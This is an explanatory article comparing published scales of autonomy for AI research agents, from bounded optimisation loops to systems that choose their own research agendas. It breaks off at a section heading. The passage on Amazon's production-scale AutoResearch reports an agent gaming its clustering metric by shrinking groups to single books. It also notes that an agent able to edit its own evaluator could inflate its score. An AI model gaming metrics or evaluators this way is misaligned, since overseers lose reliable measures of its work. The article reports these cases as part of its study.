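# Levels of autonomy in AI research systems, from solving set problems to choosing research agendas

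## What it means for a research system to be autonomous

An AI research agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out steps of a research project. It may search the literature, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and draft a paper. People call many of these systems autonomous, but they mean different things by it. They use the word both for a system that adjusts a training program unattended overnight and for one that turns a topic into a finished manuscript. Several published scales now rank research systems by how much of the work and decision-making people have handed over to them. Near the top of those scales, systems go from directing their own work on a given problem to deciding which problems are worth working on.

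### The parts of a research agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, point out that computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes independence, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes control, requiring that the language model itself direct the process and the use of tools. Under Anthropic's definition, a fixed program that calls a language model at one of its steps is not an agent, however long it runs.

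A research agent consists of a model, tools and a scaffold. The model only produces text, including code and commands. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a terminal, a literature search or the scheduler of a computing cluster. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, stores notes, assembles the prompts and runs the control loop. In each turn of the loop, the scaffold gives the model the current state of the work, executes the action the model writes and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until a stopping rule applies. Engineers also call the scaffold a "harness", but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a field in which practitioners no longer know what their colleagues mean by either word.

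AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows how little machinery an autonomous research system needs. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly et al., 2026) lists its parts: a fixed evaluation file, a training file that the agent may edit, and a page of plain-language instructions. The agent edits the training file, trains a small language model for about five minutes, and checks a single score. It keeps the change if the score has improved; otherwise, it reverts the change and tries something else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the pattern's success to this single score, which makes clear whether an experiment worked.

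### Who decides what

A research project involves decisions as much as labour. Someone has to pick a field and a question within it, propose a hypothesis, choose a method, run the experiments and analyse the results. Someone also has to decide what would count as success, when to stop and what to publish. Human researchers make these decisions out of order and revise them constantly, but we can still ask who made each one.

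A *bounded problem* is a research task whose question and test of success come from someone other than the agent. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) writes such a task as a tuple, P = (M₀, O, E_dev, E_test). M₀ is the starting material, typically a codebase with its data, which the agent tries to improve. O is the objective, which defines what counts as an improvement. E_dev is a program that scores each attempt, and the agent may use it as often as it likes. E_test scores the outcome on evidence held back from the search, so that a candidate that only exploits quirks of E_dev does not pass. All four are set before the agent starts. *EvoMaster* (2026) uses a similar list and adds the budget and the stopping rules, which also come from outside the agent.

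A *research agenda* is a set of choices about which questions to pursue, in what order, with what resources and by what standard of success. *Direction-setting* means making or changing those choices. Setting an agenda involves comparing questions, so the agenda also includes the questions somebody decided to drop.

Suppose a laboratory has a small language model that is good at arithmetic. Engineers fine-tune it (train it further) on customer-service conversations, and afterwards it gets most of its sums wrong. The engineers want to find out why a small model forgets a skill after fine-tuning. The laboratory could divide this work with an agent in at least four ways.

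A researcher suspects that the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, was too high. She writes a script that repeats the fine-tuning at three learning rates and tests the model's arithmetic after each. The agent runs the script, restarts a job that crashes and returns the scores.

*Reaching a target.* In AutoResearch, the agent works on a bounded problem. The researcher gives it the training code and a locked scoring program, and asks for the training recipe that preserves the most arithmetic ability with little loss of conversational quality. The agent tries mixing old arithmetic problems into the new data, then freezing part of the network, then a method nobody in the laboratory had thought of. It may find an excellent recipe without explaining why the model forgot arithmetic.

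*Explaining the loss.* The researcher asks only why the skill disappears, so the agent has to decide what counts as an explanation. It might check how many practice sums bring the skill back. If a few are enough, the skill was probably never erased, only hard to elicit, and "forgetting" was the wrong word. A person still chose the question, but the agent chose the test of success, so the task is no longer bounded in the strict sense.

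*Choosing the subject.* The laboratory gives the agent a month of computing time to study small language models, without mentioning forgetting. The agent reads old training records and notices that several fine-tuned models lost skills. After comparing this with two other puzzles in the records, it decides to spend the month studying forgetting. It also decides what result would make it drop the subject.

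| Decision | Running a script | Reaching a target | Explaining the loss | Choosing the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | person | person | person | person |
| Question | person | person | person | agent |
| Hypothesis | person | agent | agent | agent |
| Method | person | agent | agent | agent |
| Execution | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| Analysis | person | agent | agent | agent |
| Test of success | person | person | agent | agent |
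| When to stop | person | person | agent | agent |
| What to publish | person | person | person | agent |

Letting a system choose the research question changes few rows and transfers hardly any labour. But the question determines what all the other rows are about, so a person who has given up that choice can no longer say in advance what the month's computing will be used for. Even then, the laboratory chooses the field.

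Systems also differ in how much they let the agent change within a bounded problem. AutoResearch lets the agent rewrite any part of the training code. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to spacecraft control. Its agent may only assign new values to settings already in the editable file, and a person has to add any new kind of setting.

### Ability, permission and running time

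When people discuss a system's autonomy, they often conflate three things: what it can do, what people let it do on its own, and how long it runs before someone intervenes. The first is capability, and the second is granted autonomy, which designers can change without changing the model.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for treating granted autonomy as a design decision. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In their example, they change only the user's role and keep the agent's model, tools (a browser, code execution and a document editor) and request the same. The user asks the agent for help seeing how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

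When the user is an *operator*, they plan the work and the agent offers search terms, summaries and code completions. When the user is a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan and the two divide it. The agent reads reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis and can take over any step. A *consultant* cannot take over steps. The agent plans and executes the work, and asks the consultant which literature to read more deeply or whether the references look reliable. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it needs a password, a sign-off or help with an obstacle it cannot get past. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

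The model is equally able in all five cases, so the level of autonomy does not measure skill. An agent can also have a great deal of autonomy with very little power to act. Feng and colleagues describe one that can use only a calculator and processes sums in the background all day without supervision.

Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when somebody tries to measure it. The essay proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent alone on a task and, if it falls short of a pass mark, gradually add help until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level of autonomy. But that minimum mostly reflects the agent's capability. A strong agent could pass the test alone and still operate near the bottom of the scale in daily use, because its designers require it to consult a person before every action.

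Usage records show that people let an agent do more without approval as they gain experience with it, even when the product stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

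The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Only a very small share of turns ran long. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic compares these times with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models at the time, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures the difficulty of the task in human hours, not the model's running time, which may be far shorter. Anthropic infers from the gap that models could handle more independence than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The inference is plausible but loose, because the two measures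 are not directly comparable, as Anthropic itself warns, and the sessions come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

A system may also run for a long time simply because it was instructed to. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent searches for statistical models that are easy to interpret, and its prompt includes an instruction not to pause and ask whether to continue. Such an instruction can lengthen a run without changing the underlying language model's abilities.

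### Long runs without an agenda

The user chooses the subject in all five user roles. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so every level starts with a request. In the observer version of their example, the agent writes its own research questions and picks its own datasets, but only within the topic the user asked about, generative AI and the American economy.

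The same holds for loops that run for months. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks in Amazon's book-recommendation system. Their agents could read the evaluator but not modify it. This restriction is useful because an agent that can edit its own scoring program can raise its score by doing so. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) lists an evaluator outside the agent's control as one of the things that make these loops practical and auditable.

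The drawback of locking the evaluator showed in the part of the Amazon project that sorted books into a hierarchy of groups. The main score rewarded similarity within each group. The agent discovered that it could raise this score by making the groups ever finer, and the lower levels of the hierarchy collapsed into groups of one book, which are useless for browsing. Engineers had to add a limit and a further measure of usability. Across 15 runs the agent never met all three of the resulting criteria at once, and according to Chandran and colleagues it never questioned whether the metric was right or the targets feasible. In the other half of the project, an agent did show initiative within the problem it was given, designing without human direction a fallback method that extended coverage of the catalogue 5.8 times. Because the designers had locked the evaluator, the results of the twelve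 weeks don't show whether the agent would have chosen a better one if allowed to.

With more time, such a loop makes more attempts, but the space it searches and the score it uses stay the same. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that nobody can tell from the metric which directions to abandon or which results deserve a closer look, and that a loop with no outside source of direction tends to settle into small refinements of its current best result.

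In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) recorded every human intervention in a project of this kind, so readers can see where the direction came from. For about ten weeks, a single agent worked on the design of an image-recognition network under an unusual constraint, testing roughly 100 hypotheses in some 2,400 hours of processor time. It chose each hypothesis, wrote the code, interpreted the result and decided whether to keep the change. The two researchers supplied the question, the constraint, the budget and the rule for keeping changes. They also opened access to the literature, raised the scale of the problem, and told the agent to favour structural changes when progress stalled. Later they demanded bolder hypotheses and offered five example directions, and the agent's hypotheses after that included adaptations of all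 five.

Safdar and Saadeldin call these interventions strategic and stress that the agent made every tactical decision. That is accurate, but the strategic decisions are the ones that make up a research agenda. Their record covers one run of one agent on one problem, so it is not evidence of how another agent would have behaved with less restrictive instructions. The rule for keeping changes accepted only immediate improvements, and the researchers attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps to that rule rather than to the model. The researchers stopped the project when they saw the gains level off.

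## The published scales of research autonomy

Engineers graded automation by level long before anyone applied the idea to science. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model with types as well as levels, so that a machine could have one level of automation for analysing information and another for acting on it. The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' simpler scale for self-driving cars.

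The SAE scale has six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives with varying amounts of help. At level 3, the system drives in certain settings, such as motorways, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as certain conditions hold. At level 5, the system drives anywhere, and the passenger only names a destination.

Scales of research autonomy copy the SAE driving scale's numbered levels and the point in the middle where the system takes over from the person. The analogy fails at the highest level. The SAE could call level 5 full automation even though the passenger still chooses the destination, because that choice is not part of driving. The equivalent choice in research is which question to study, and making it is part of a scientist's job. Anyone who adapts the scale must therefore either stop where the SAE did or add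 a further level, and the published scales differ on this.

### Scales that end with the choice of problems

Koichi Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, proposes seven levels of autonomy for experimental science in *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* (2024). He numbers them 0 to 6 and sorts them by what a person still has to supply.

At level 0 the person supplies a program and the computer runs it. At level 1 the person supplies a space of possible answers and a function for scoring them, and the machine searches entirely by calculation, as a Go program does. At level 2 the person supplies the same two things, but each score comes from a real experiment. One of Takahashi's examples is a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 700 experiments in seven days and found a more efficient photocatalyst.

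At level 3 the machine proposes hypotheses, but only in a form that a person fixed beforehand, such as an equation or a network of reactions in a cell. At level 4 it can also change the form, as astronomers did when they explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by adding an unseen planet, Neptune, to their model rather than adjusting the numbers already in it. A person still chooses the subject at level 4 and the function that scores how informative a result is. At level 5 the person supplies only the purpose of the research, which may be a single hypothesis to test, and the machine works out how to measure progress. At level 6 the person supplies nothing.

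Takahashi ranks testing a person's hypothesis above inventing one because a person who can supply any hypothesis at all has not framed the problem, so the machine must first understand what the request means. Level 6 adds spontaneity. An autonomous system pursues a goal without supervision, wherever the goal came from, while a spontaneous one also generates the goal. His level 5 therefore resembles the SAE's level 5, where a person names the destination, and his level 6 has no counterpart in driving.

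Ross King, whose robot Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, also ends his scale with the choice of problems. His scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) has six levels. A level 0 system is an ordinary computational tool, and a level 1 system performs one bounded task. A level 2 system joins several tasks, but people have to select, approve and pass information along. At level 3 the system chooses experiments, runs them and updates a model, but people define the question and the range of experiments.

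The top two levels in King's scale differ in who sets the research programme. At level 4, "research-programme autonomy", people set a broad domain, high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points, and the system forms subsidiary questions within that frame. At level 5, the system identifies important problems for itself and creates new concepts and experimental methods. King judges that present systems rarely decide independently which problems are important.

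The scale in *From Copilots to Colleagues* (Chen, 2026) starts from software and reaches the same end point. L1 is code completion. At L2, a person approves every action, and at L3, the agent takes 10 to 100 actions between checkpoints. An L4 agent receives an objective, works for hours or days and delivers a finished product for a person to evaluate. An L5 agent selects its own problems, divides resources among projects and builds on its own earlier results.

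Chen sets three tests for L5, and a system that fails one of them does not qualify:

- It must pick questions from an open-ended space, without human prompting, by its own assessment of their importance and tractability.
- It must abandon failing approaches and invent methods that were absent from its training data.
- Its findings must strike independent experts as new and sound when the experts don't know what produced them.

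According to the survey, no current system passes all three tests. The tests are also hard to reconcile with the survey's summary of L5, in which a person still sets the research area.

Chen's own AI framework generated the survey, producing the first draft in 76 minutes. The survey reports that two experts independently applied the levels to eight further systems and agreed closely (κ = 0.81, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). Eight systems is a small sample, and an AI wrote the account of the experts' ratings, so this result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it, though readers can judge the definitions without it.

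### Scales that end somewhere else

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, tracks across its levels L0 to L4 who controls the workflow, who executes the tasks, who has the authority to validate results, and who is responsible for them. At L0 people do everything. At L1 AI helps with bounded jobs such as summarising papers. At L2 it executes substantial parts of the research, while people set the agenda, verify the output and decide what to accept. At L3 it coordinates larger portions of the workflow and produces credible results without people routinely checking each consequential step. At L4 people are no longer needed for ordinary work, although institutions may still audit it afterwards.

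An L4 system must formulate research problems, among other tasks. But L4 differs from L3 in that the work goes on without people, and a system could meet that condition on problems that somebody else supplied. The survey treats L4 as an upper bound and finds no mature example even of L3. It also predicts that the attainable level will depend on the field. Systems can go further in computer science and mathematics, where results are easy to rerun and check, than in medicine, wet-lab biology and the social sciences, where experiments are slower and evidence is more mixed.

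The research organisation Epoch AI rates tasks instead of systems. Its model is O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks and that economists use to study automation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) does the same for a single occupation, research at a leading AI company. It lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and gives each a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, refer to such ratings as automation levels, AL0 to AL5:

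- AL0, not used: AI adds nothing to the task.
- AL1, marginal: AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a text, but doesn't change how the work gets done.
- AL2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- AL3, collaborates: AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces.
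- AL4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- AL5, autonomous: AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

An AL5 rating describes how a task gets done, not who decided it should be done. A system could reach AL5 at monitoring training runs without having any say in whether to start them.

The scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) stops earlier still. The paper is a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, and its five levels describe ways of working. At Level 0, researchers work without AI. At Level 1, the AI is a consultant that answers questions in a chat window. At Level 2, it is a typist that writes code or text but never runs the code. At Level 3, it is a collaborator that implements a task, runs the code and responds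 to the results, and then the researcher assigns the next task.

At Level 4 the AI becomes a "research associate". The researcher provides a question, some background and an outline plan, and the agent works through experiments for hours or days. The longest session so far ran for over 20 hours. The researcher reads the agent's report from time to time, changes its priorities and decides what deserves publication. Zimmer and colleagues count this steering as part of Level 4, not a drop to Level 3. They designed the scale to help people use existing tools, so its highest level describes the framework they offer. In *AutoResearch AI*'s terms, that level would be L2.

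Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, define four levels, each with a formula. At Level 1 a scientist picks a type of model and a dataset, and training finds the version of the model with the lowest average error. It makes predictions and takes no further action. At Level 2 an agent receives a goal G and a set of tools T. It chooses its actions a₀, a₁, … by a policy π, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action:

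a₀, a₁, …, aₙ ~ π(· | G, T)

The goal stands to the right of the bar, among the things the agent takes as given. Once the agent has finished, control returns to the scientist. At Level 3 the agent conducts the whole cycle of discovery, and its best policy π* is the one that gathers the most information over an unlimited run:

π* = argmax E[ Σₜ γᵗ · I(Hₜ ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the agent's knowledge and evidence at step t, and Hₜ is its current set of hypotheses, which it may change. I is the information about those hypotheses that the agent expects to gain from its next step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later gains count for less.

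G no longer appears in this formula, but according to the accompanying text, the scientist still sets broad research directions and supplies a set of goals, and the agent pursues subsets of those goals. The formula could not produce a sensible agenda by itself, because it rewards information regardless of its importance. An agent could score well by settling thousands of trivial questions.

Level 4, which Wei and colleagues place in the future, is for a system that invents new instruments, methods or conceptual frameworks:

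π*_gen = argmax E[ Φ(f_new) ]

Φ is the "generative potential" of a new framework f_new, meaning the power and scope of the questions the framework makes possible. It is the only term in the four formulas that concerns the value of questions, and its definition gives no method for calculating it.

The table compares the top two levels of each scale on two decisions.

| Scale | Level | Who chooses the question | Who validates the result |
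|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi | 5 | person, by stating the purpose | system, by a measure it devises |
| | 6 | system | system |
| King | 4 | people set goals and domain; system forms subsidiary questions | system, with human review points |
| | 5 | system | system |
| Chen | L4 | person | person, at the end |
| | L5 | system, within an area a person sets | independent experts, for the system to qualify |
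| *AutoResearch AI* | L3 | not specified | system, with people handling exceptions |
| | L4 | system, though this is not what separates L4 from L3 | system, with possible later audit |
| Epoch AI | AL4 | person, through a high-level request | person |
| | AL5 | not specified | system, with little or no human involvement |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 3 | researcher | researcher, after each task |
| | 4 | researcher | researcher, periodically and at the end |
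| Wei and colleagues | 3 | person sets directions; system forms hypotheses | person |
| | 4 | system, through the frameworks it invents | not specified |

The agent that has to explain why a small language model forgets arithmetic might reliably do everything after that request, including checking its own conclusions. It would then be one step short of the top of Takahashi, King and Chen's scale, because a person chose the question. It would be rated AL5 on every task it performed, and it would meet the condition that separates L4 from L3 in *AutoResearch AI*. Whether its work counts as "fully autonomous research" depends on the scale.

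### One system with several ranks

The AI Scientist, a program from Sakana AI, generates ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes papers about them. *AutoResearch AI* puts it and its successor at L2. The 2026 description of *AI for Science*, a workshop at the major machine-learning conference ICML, arranges systems from "tool" through "co-author" to "founder" and lists The AI Scientist among those approaching founder. Chen assigns it L4 out of five. Takahashi gives it level 4 on his scale of 0 to 6, but only within a narrow area.

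The two ranks differ even though both sources agree on what the program does. *AutoResearch AI* ranks it at L2 because researchers still have to judge whether its papers are valid, new and reproducible, and decide whether to accept them. A system stays at L2 as long as people do this, however many steps it links together. Chen describes the same division of labour but ranks the program at L4, because nobody has to approve anything during the run and a person evaluates only the final output.

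Takahashi puts The AI Scientist at his level 4, where no person fixes the form of the hypotheses, because it writes them in ordinary language. He restricts the rank because a hypothesis in machine learning is often just a proposal for raising a well-defined performance score, and a language model can turn that proposal directly into code. Hypotheses about cells or chemicals are harder to connect to an experiment.

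The ICML rank is the hardest to defend. In their workshop description, the organisers credit The AI Scientist with generating ideas, designing experiments and writing papers, but they never define a founder. They describe a co-author as AI that carries out substantial research steps "within human-defined problem spaces", and The AI Scientist fits that description. King observes that its insights remain largely incremental and tightly bounded by the code it starts from. The organisers also complain that the three roles have no shared definitions, and they offer the workshop as a place to write some.

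The L2 rank also has a weakness. If needing other people to accept their papers were enough to keep researchers at L2, most professors would rank there. *AutoResearch AI* distinguishes routine verification from a later audit, but the two are hard to tell apart when a system hands over a finished paper. The better argument for a low rank is that the papers are too unreliable to go unchecked, but this concerns their quality, not who controlled the work.

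Ratings of Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes and ranks biomedical hypotheses, vary even more. *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2, while Wei and colleagues name it as an example of Level 3, which they call full agentic discovery. Chen lists it among the systems that come closest to L5.

### Whether one ladder is enough

A single scale works when the things it measures increase together. Research autonomy scales combine control (how much the system decides without people), scope (how wide a range of problems it can handle) and quality (how good its results are), which often don't increase together.

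The SAE scale measures scope as well as control, since a level 5 car differs from a level 4 car in being able to drive anywhere. Takahashi deliberately left the difficulty of the scientific problem out of his scale. He expects that a system could soon reach level 4 on trivial problems while automation of harder ones stays at level 2 or below. He also treats performance as independent of level. His example is an artificial cell with gene circuits capable of simple symbol processing. If the cell used trial and error to build its own representation of its surroundings and find the responses it needed to survive, it would, in a broad sense, be at level 6, while the robot that found a better photocatalyst is at level 2.

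Other scales include quality in the definition. *AutoResearch AI* requires scientifically credible output for L3. Chen's L5 requires findings that impress experts, so an agent that set its whole agenda but chose badly would not qualify. Chen's scale also counts running time, with hours to days for L4 and weeks to months for L5. A loop that adjusted one training file for a month would match L5's running time without making any of the choices expected at L5. The survey concedes that two L4 systems may differ radically in reliability and field. It adds that the comparison with driving may mislead, because driving has well-defined safety constraints, whereas in research people decide among themselves what counts as success.

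A scale also puts abilities in a fixed order, but a system might choose its questions freely and still need people to check every answer. According to the ICML description, FutureHouse's system Kosmos identified and pursued questions without human guidance. If people have to verify what Kosmos finds, it belongs at L2 in *AutoResearch AI*, yet its choice of questions would put it near the top of scales whose highest level is choosing questions. Takahashi, who wanted a roadmap for technical development, admits that the number and order of the intermediate levels are partly arbitrary and depend on what the scale is for.

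King restricts the scale to human intervention. He reports capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk separately, and says that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. This is the cleanest of the proposals, but his top level doesn't quite keep to it, because a level 5 system must be able to identify "important" problems, which is a matter of quality. It is difficult to define the choice of an agenda without saying something about how good the choice is. If the definition left out "important", the level would be too easy to reach, because a program that drew its topics at random from the literature would be choosing its problems without human intervention.

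Other papers rank systems by level and add a second measure. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, ranks systems as tool, analyst or scientist. It separately considers the gap between what a system can propose and what people can trust, and argues that this gap holds autonomous science back more than raw capability does. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses two scales for AI agents in general, one for capability and one for granted autonomy. An agent's capability level informs its autonomy level but doesn't determine it.

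Autonomy can be rated separately for each task instead of once for a whole system. Zimmer and colleagues say that a researcher may use several of their levels within one project, and that even a highly autonomous agent can delegate subtasks to less autonomous components. The developers of the language model *ZGCM-1* (2026) rated their agents' autonomy higher for running and monitoring experiments than for designing the model's architecture. Epoch AI splits a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and it divides work that calls for research taste more finely.

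Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that a list of human tasks could miss research that AI systems conduct in some other way. Combining the ratings is harder still, because someone has to decide how much each task matters. Choosing a research question might be only one of sixty tasks. If a company automated nearly all the others but humans still chose the research questions, its average rating would barely reflect the human role.

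Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the work by function instead. They separate executing research, reviewing it, and making decisions, and they consider the handover complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all three. They divide decision-making into authorization, which means approving consequential steps such as an expensive training run or the release of a model, and direction-setting, which means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. These terms make it easy to describe a company where AI does all the execution and humans set the agenda. But direction-setting combines two decisions that different parties can make. An agent may choose every experiment in a project whose question it had no part in choosing.

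## How choosing a research question differs from answering one

An agent working on a bounded problem looks for the action a that scores highest on an evaluator E:

a* = argmax E(a)

In AutoResearch, a is an edit to the training file and E is the locked scoring program. An agent that sets an agenda must choose both a question q and an evaluator E_q for it. It also needs a standard, V(q, E_q), for comparing these pairs. Without V, the agent could pick an evaluator that gives every answer full marks. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the need for V makes agenda-setting a different kind of activity or only a larger search.

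### Ill-structured problems and problem finding

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked on this question long before language models existed. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), he lists six conditions that make a problem well structured:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
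3. It can represent the permitted moves, and any other moves it might consider.
4. It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

Designing a house meets almost none of the criteria for a well-structured problem. The client gives the architect a number of rooms and a budget, but there is no test yet for a good design, and nobody could list in advance every structure and material the architect might consider. Simon nevertheless thinks a machine could do the work by ordinary methods. One part of the machine solves a small problem, such as designing a heating system that maintains a given temperature using one of several fuels. Another part uses features of the design so far to retrieve further requirements, goals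 and options from memory. The machine is always working on a well-structured problem, but that problem keeps changing. Simon concludes that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, use Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems to describe the current limits of AI. They argue that language models do well on well-structured tasks but often fall short at finding problems. This is an odd use of Simon, who wrote his paper to deny that ill-structured problems are beyond machines. Ting and colleagues leave open whether future AI will be able to find problems.

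Simon's example of an architect doesn't explain how researchers choose a question either, because a client has already commissioned a house. The architect decides what sort of house to build but doesn't have to ask whether the town needs a school instead.

Psychologists who study that earlier step call it "problem finding". Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels gave 31 art students a set of objects to arrange and draw, so each student had to decide what the picture would be about before working out how to draw it. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, a problem-finding approach led to greater creativity and more success in creative careers. The study was small and the researchers could not assign the approach at random, so the results are better evidence of a link than of a cause.

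*Problem Finding and Problem Invention* defines finding as picking the most important and tractable problems out of many, and invention as seeing such a problem where other people see none. An agent could attempt finding by ranking a published list of open questions, but for invention it would have to notice a problem missing from every list.

Choosing a question may also not always come before answering it. *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"* proposes that people often discover a need and its solution together, for instance when they come across something and only then realise what it is useful for. An agent tied to its original question would discard such a find.

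### Four grades of choice

Research agents already make many choices, and it helps to sort them by the standard used to judge each one. The examples in the table come from the laboratory whose small language model lost the ability to do arithmetic.

| What the agent chooses | Example | What the choice answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | check whether a few practice sums bring the skill back | the question |
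| Questions within a field | study forgetting instead of two other puzzles | the needs of the field |
| Fields | leave language models for battery materials | a standard for comparing fields |
| Standards of worth | value explanations above performance | other standards, if anything |

Subgoals are the easiest to judge because they either help answer the question or don't. Standards for what is worth researching are the hardest, because an agent can defend one standard only by appealing to another.

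An agent may appear to choose at one level of autonomy when the wording of a person's instructions largely determines its choice. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Ko Fujimura (2026) describes 13 development runs, with different instructions, of a system he built in which a coding agent formulates its own research question. The first run's instructions named no field and no way of selecting a question. The agent listed two candidates, chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. When the instructions named computer science, it mostly chose topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one of these runs, 7 of its 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, topics that resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the run.

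Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that could be studied with open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and the agent studied the monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water. Fujimura says this changed the agent's area rather than giving it more freedom. Other instructions changed too, so the runs were not controlled comparisons, but the agent clearly chose questions within an area that a person had set in a sentence or two. A person also set the standard for judging candidates. In the final version, the agent scored them on seven qualities listed in the instructions, including impact, novelty and feasibility.

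### One budget and three directions

Philosophers of science call deciding which ideas to work on "pursuit", and distinguish it from generating ideas and from accepting them as knowledge. Ting and colleagues quote the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who thought that testing a hypothesis takes so much time, energy and money that economy would override every other consideration.

Suppose the laboratory can fund only one of three directions.

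| Direction | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better fine-tuning recipes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| An explanation of forgetting | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| A way to read a model's knowledge from its weights | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

The explanation of forgetting has the higher expected value. But suppose a way to read a model's knowledge would also make possible later projects that nobody can attempt today, raising its value to 30. Its expected value is then 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, well above that of the explanation of forgetting. It is the better choice whenever its value exceeds 18.

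A pilot study could improve the estimates of the chances. If it raised the estimated chance of successfully reading a model's knowledge above 0.09, that direction would rank first even at a value of 10. But no experiment within the budget can measure whether the value is 10 or 30, because it depends on projects that don't exist yet. Once somebody has filled in the table, an agent needs only arithmetic to choose correctly, so the person who entered 10 instead of 30 has in effect already made the choice.

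The laboratory might change 10 to 30 for either of two reasons. It might predict that later work will build on the result. An agent could base that forecast on the history of similar tools, and somebody could check it in ten years. Or the laboratory might decide that it cares more about understanding models than about selling them, in which case no observation could ever show that 30 was the right number.

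The table also assumes that all three values share a unit. Simon ran into this problem as a student in 1935, when he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. As he recalls in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987), economics had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. Nobody in Milwaukee reasoned that way, and he couldn't see how they could, because they had no common measure of the two benefits. Officials instead favoured whatever their own department was responsible for.

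Research questions can be compared on several criteria. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) lists information gain, uncertainty reduction, relevance to a mission, risk and cost, and warns that these can conflict. It cites experiments by O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuned models produced hypotheses that an AI judge rated more feasible but less novel.

### A difference of kind or of degree

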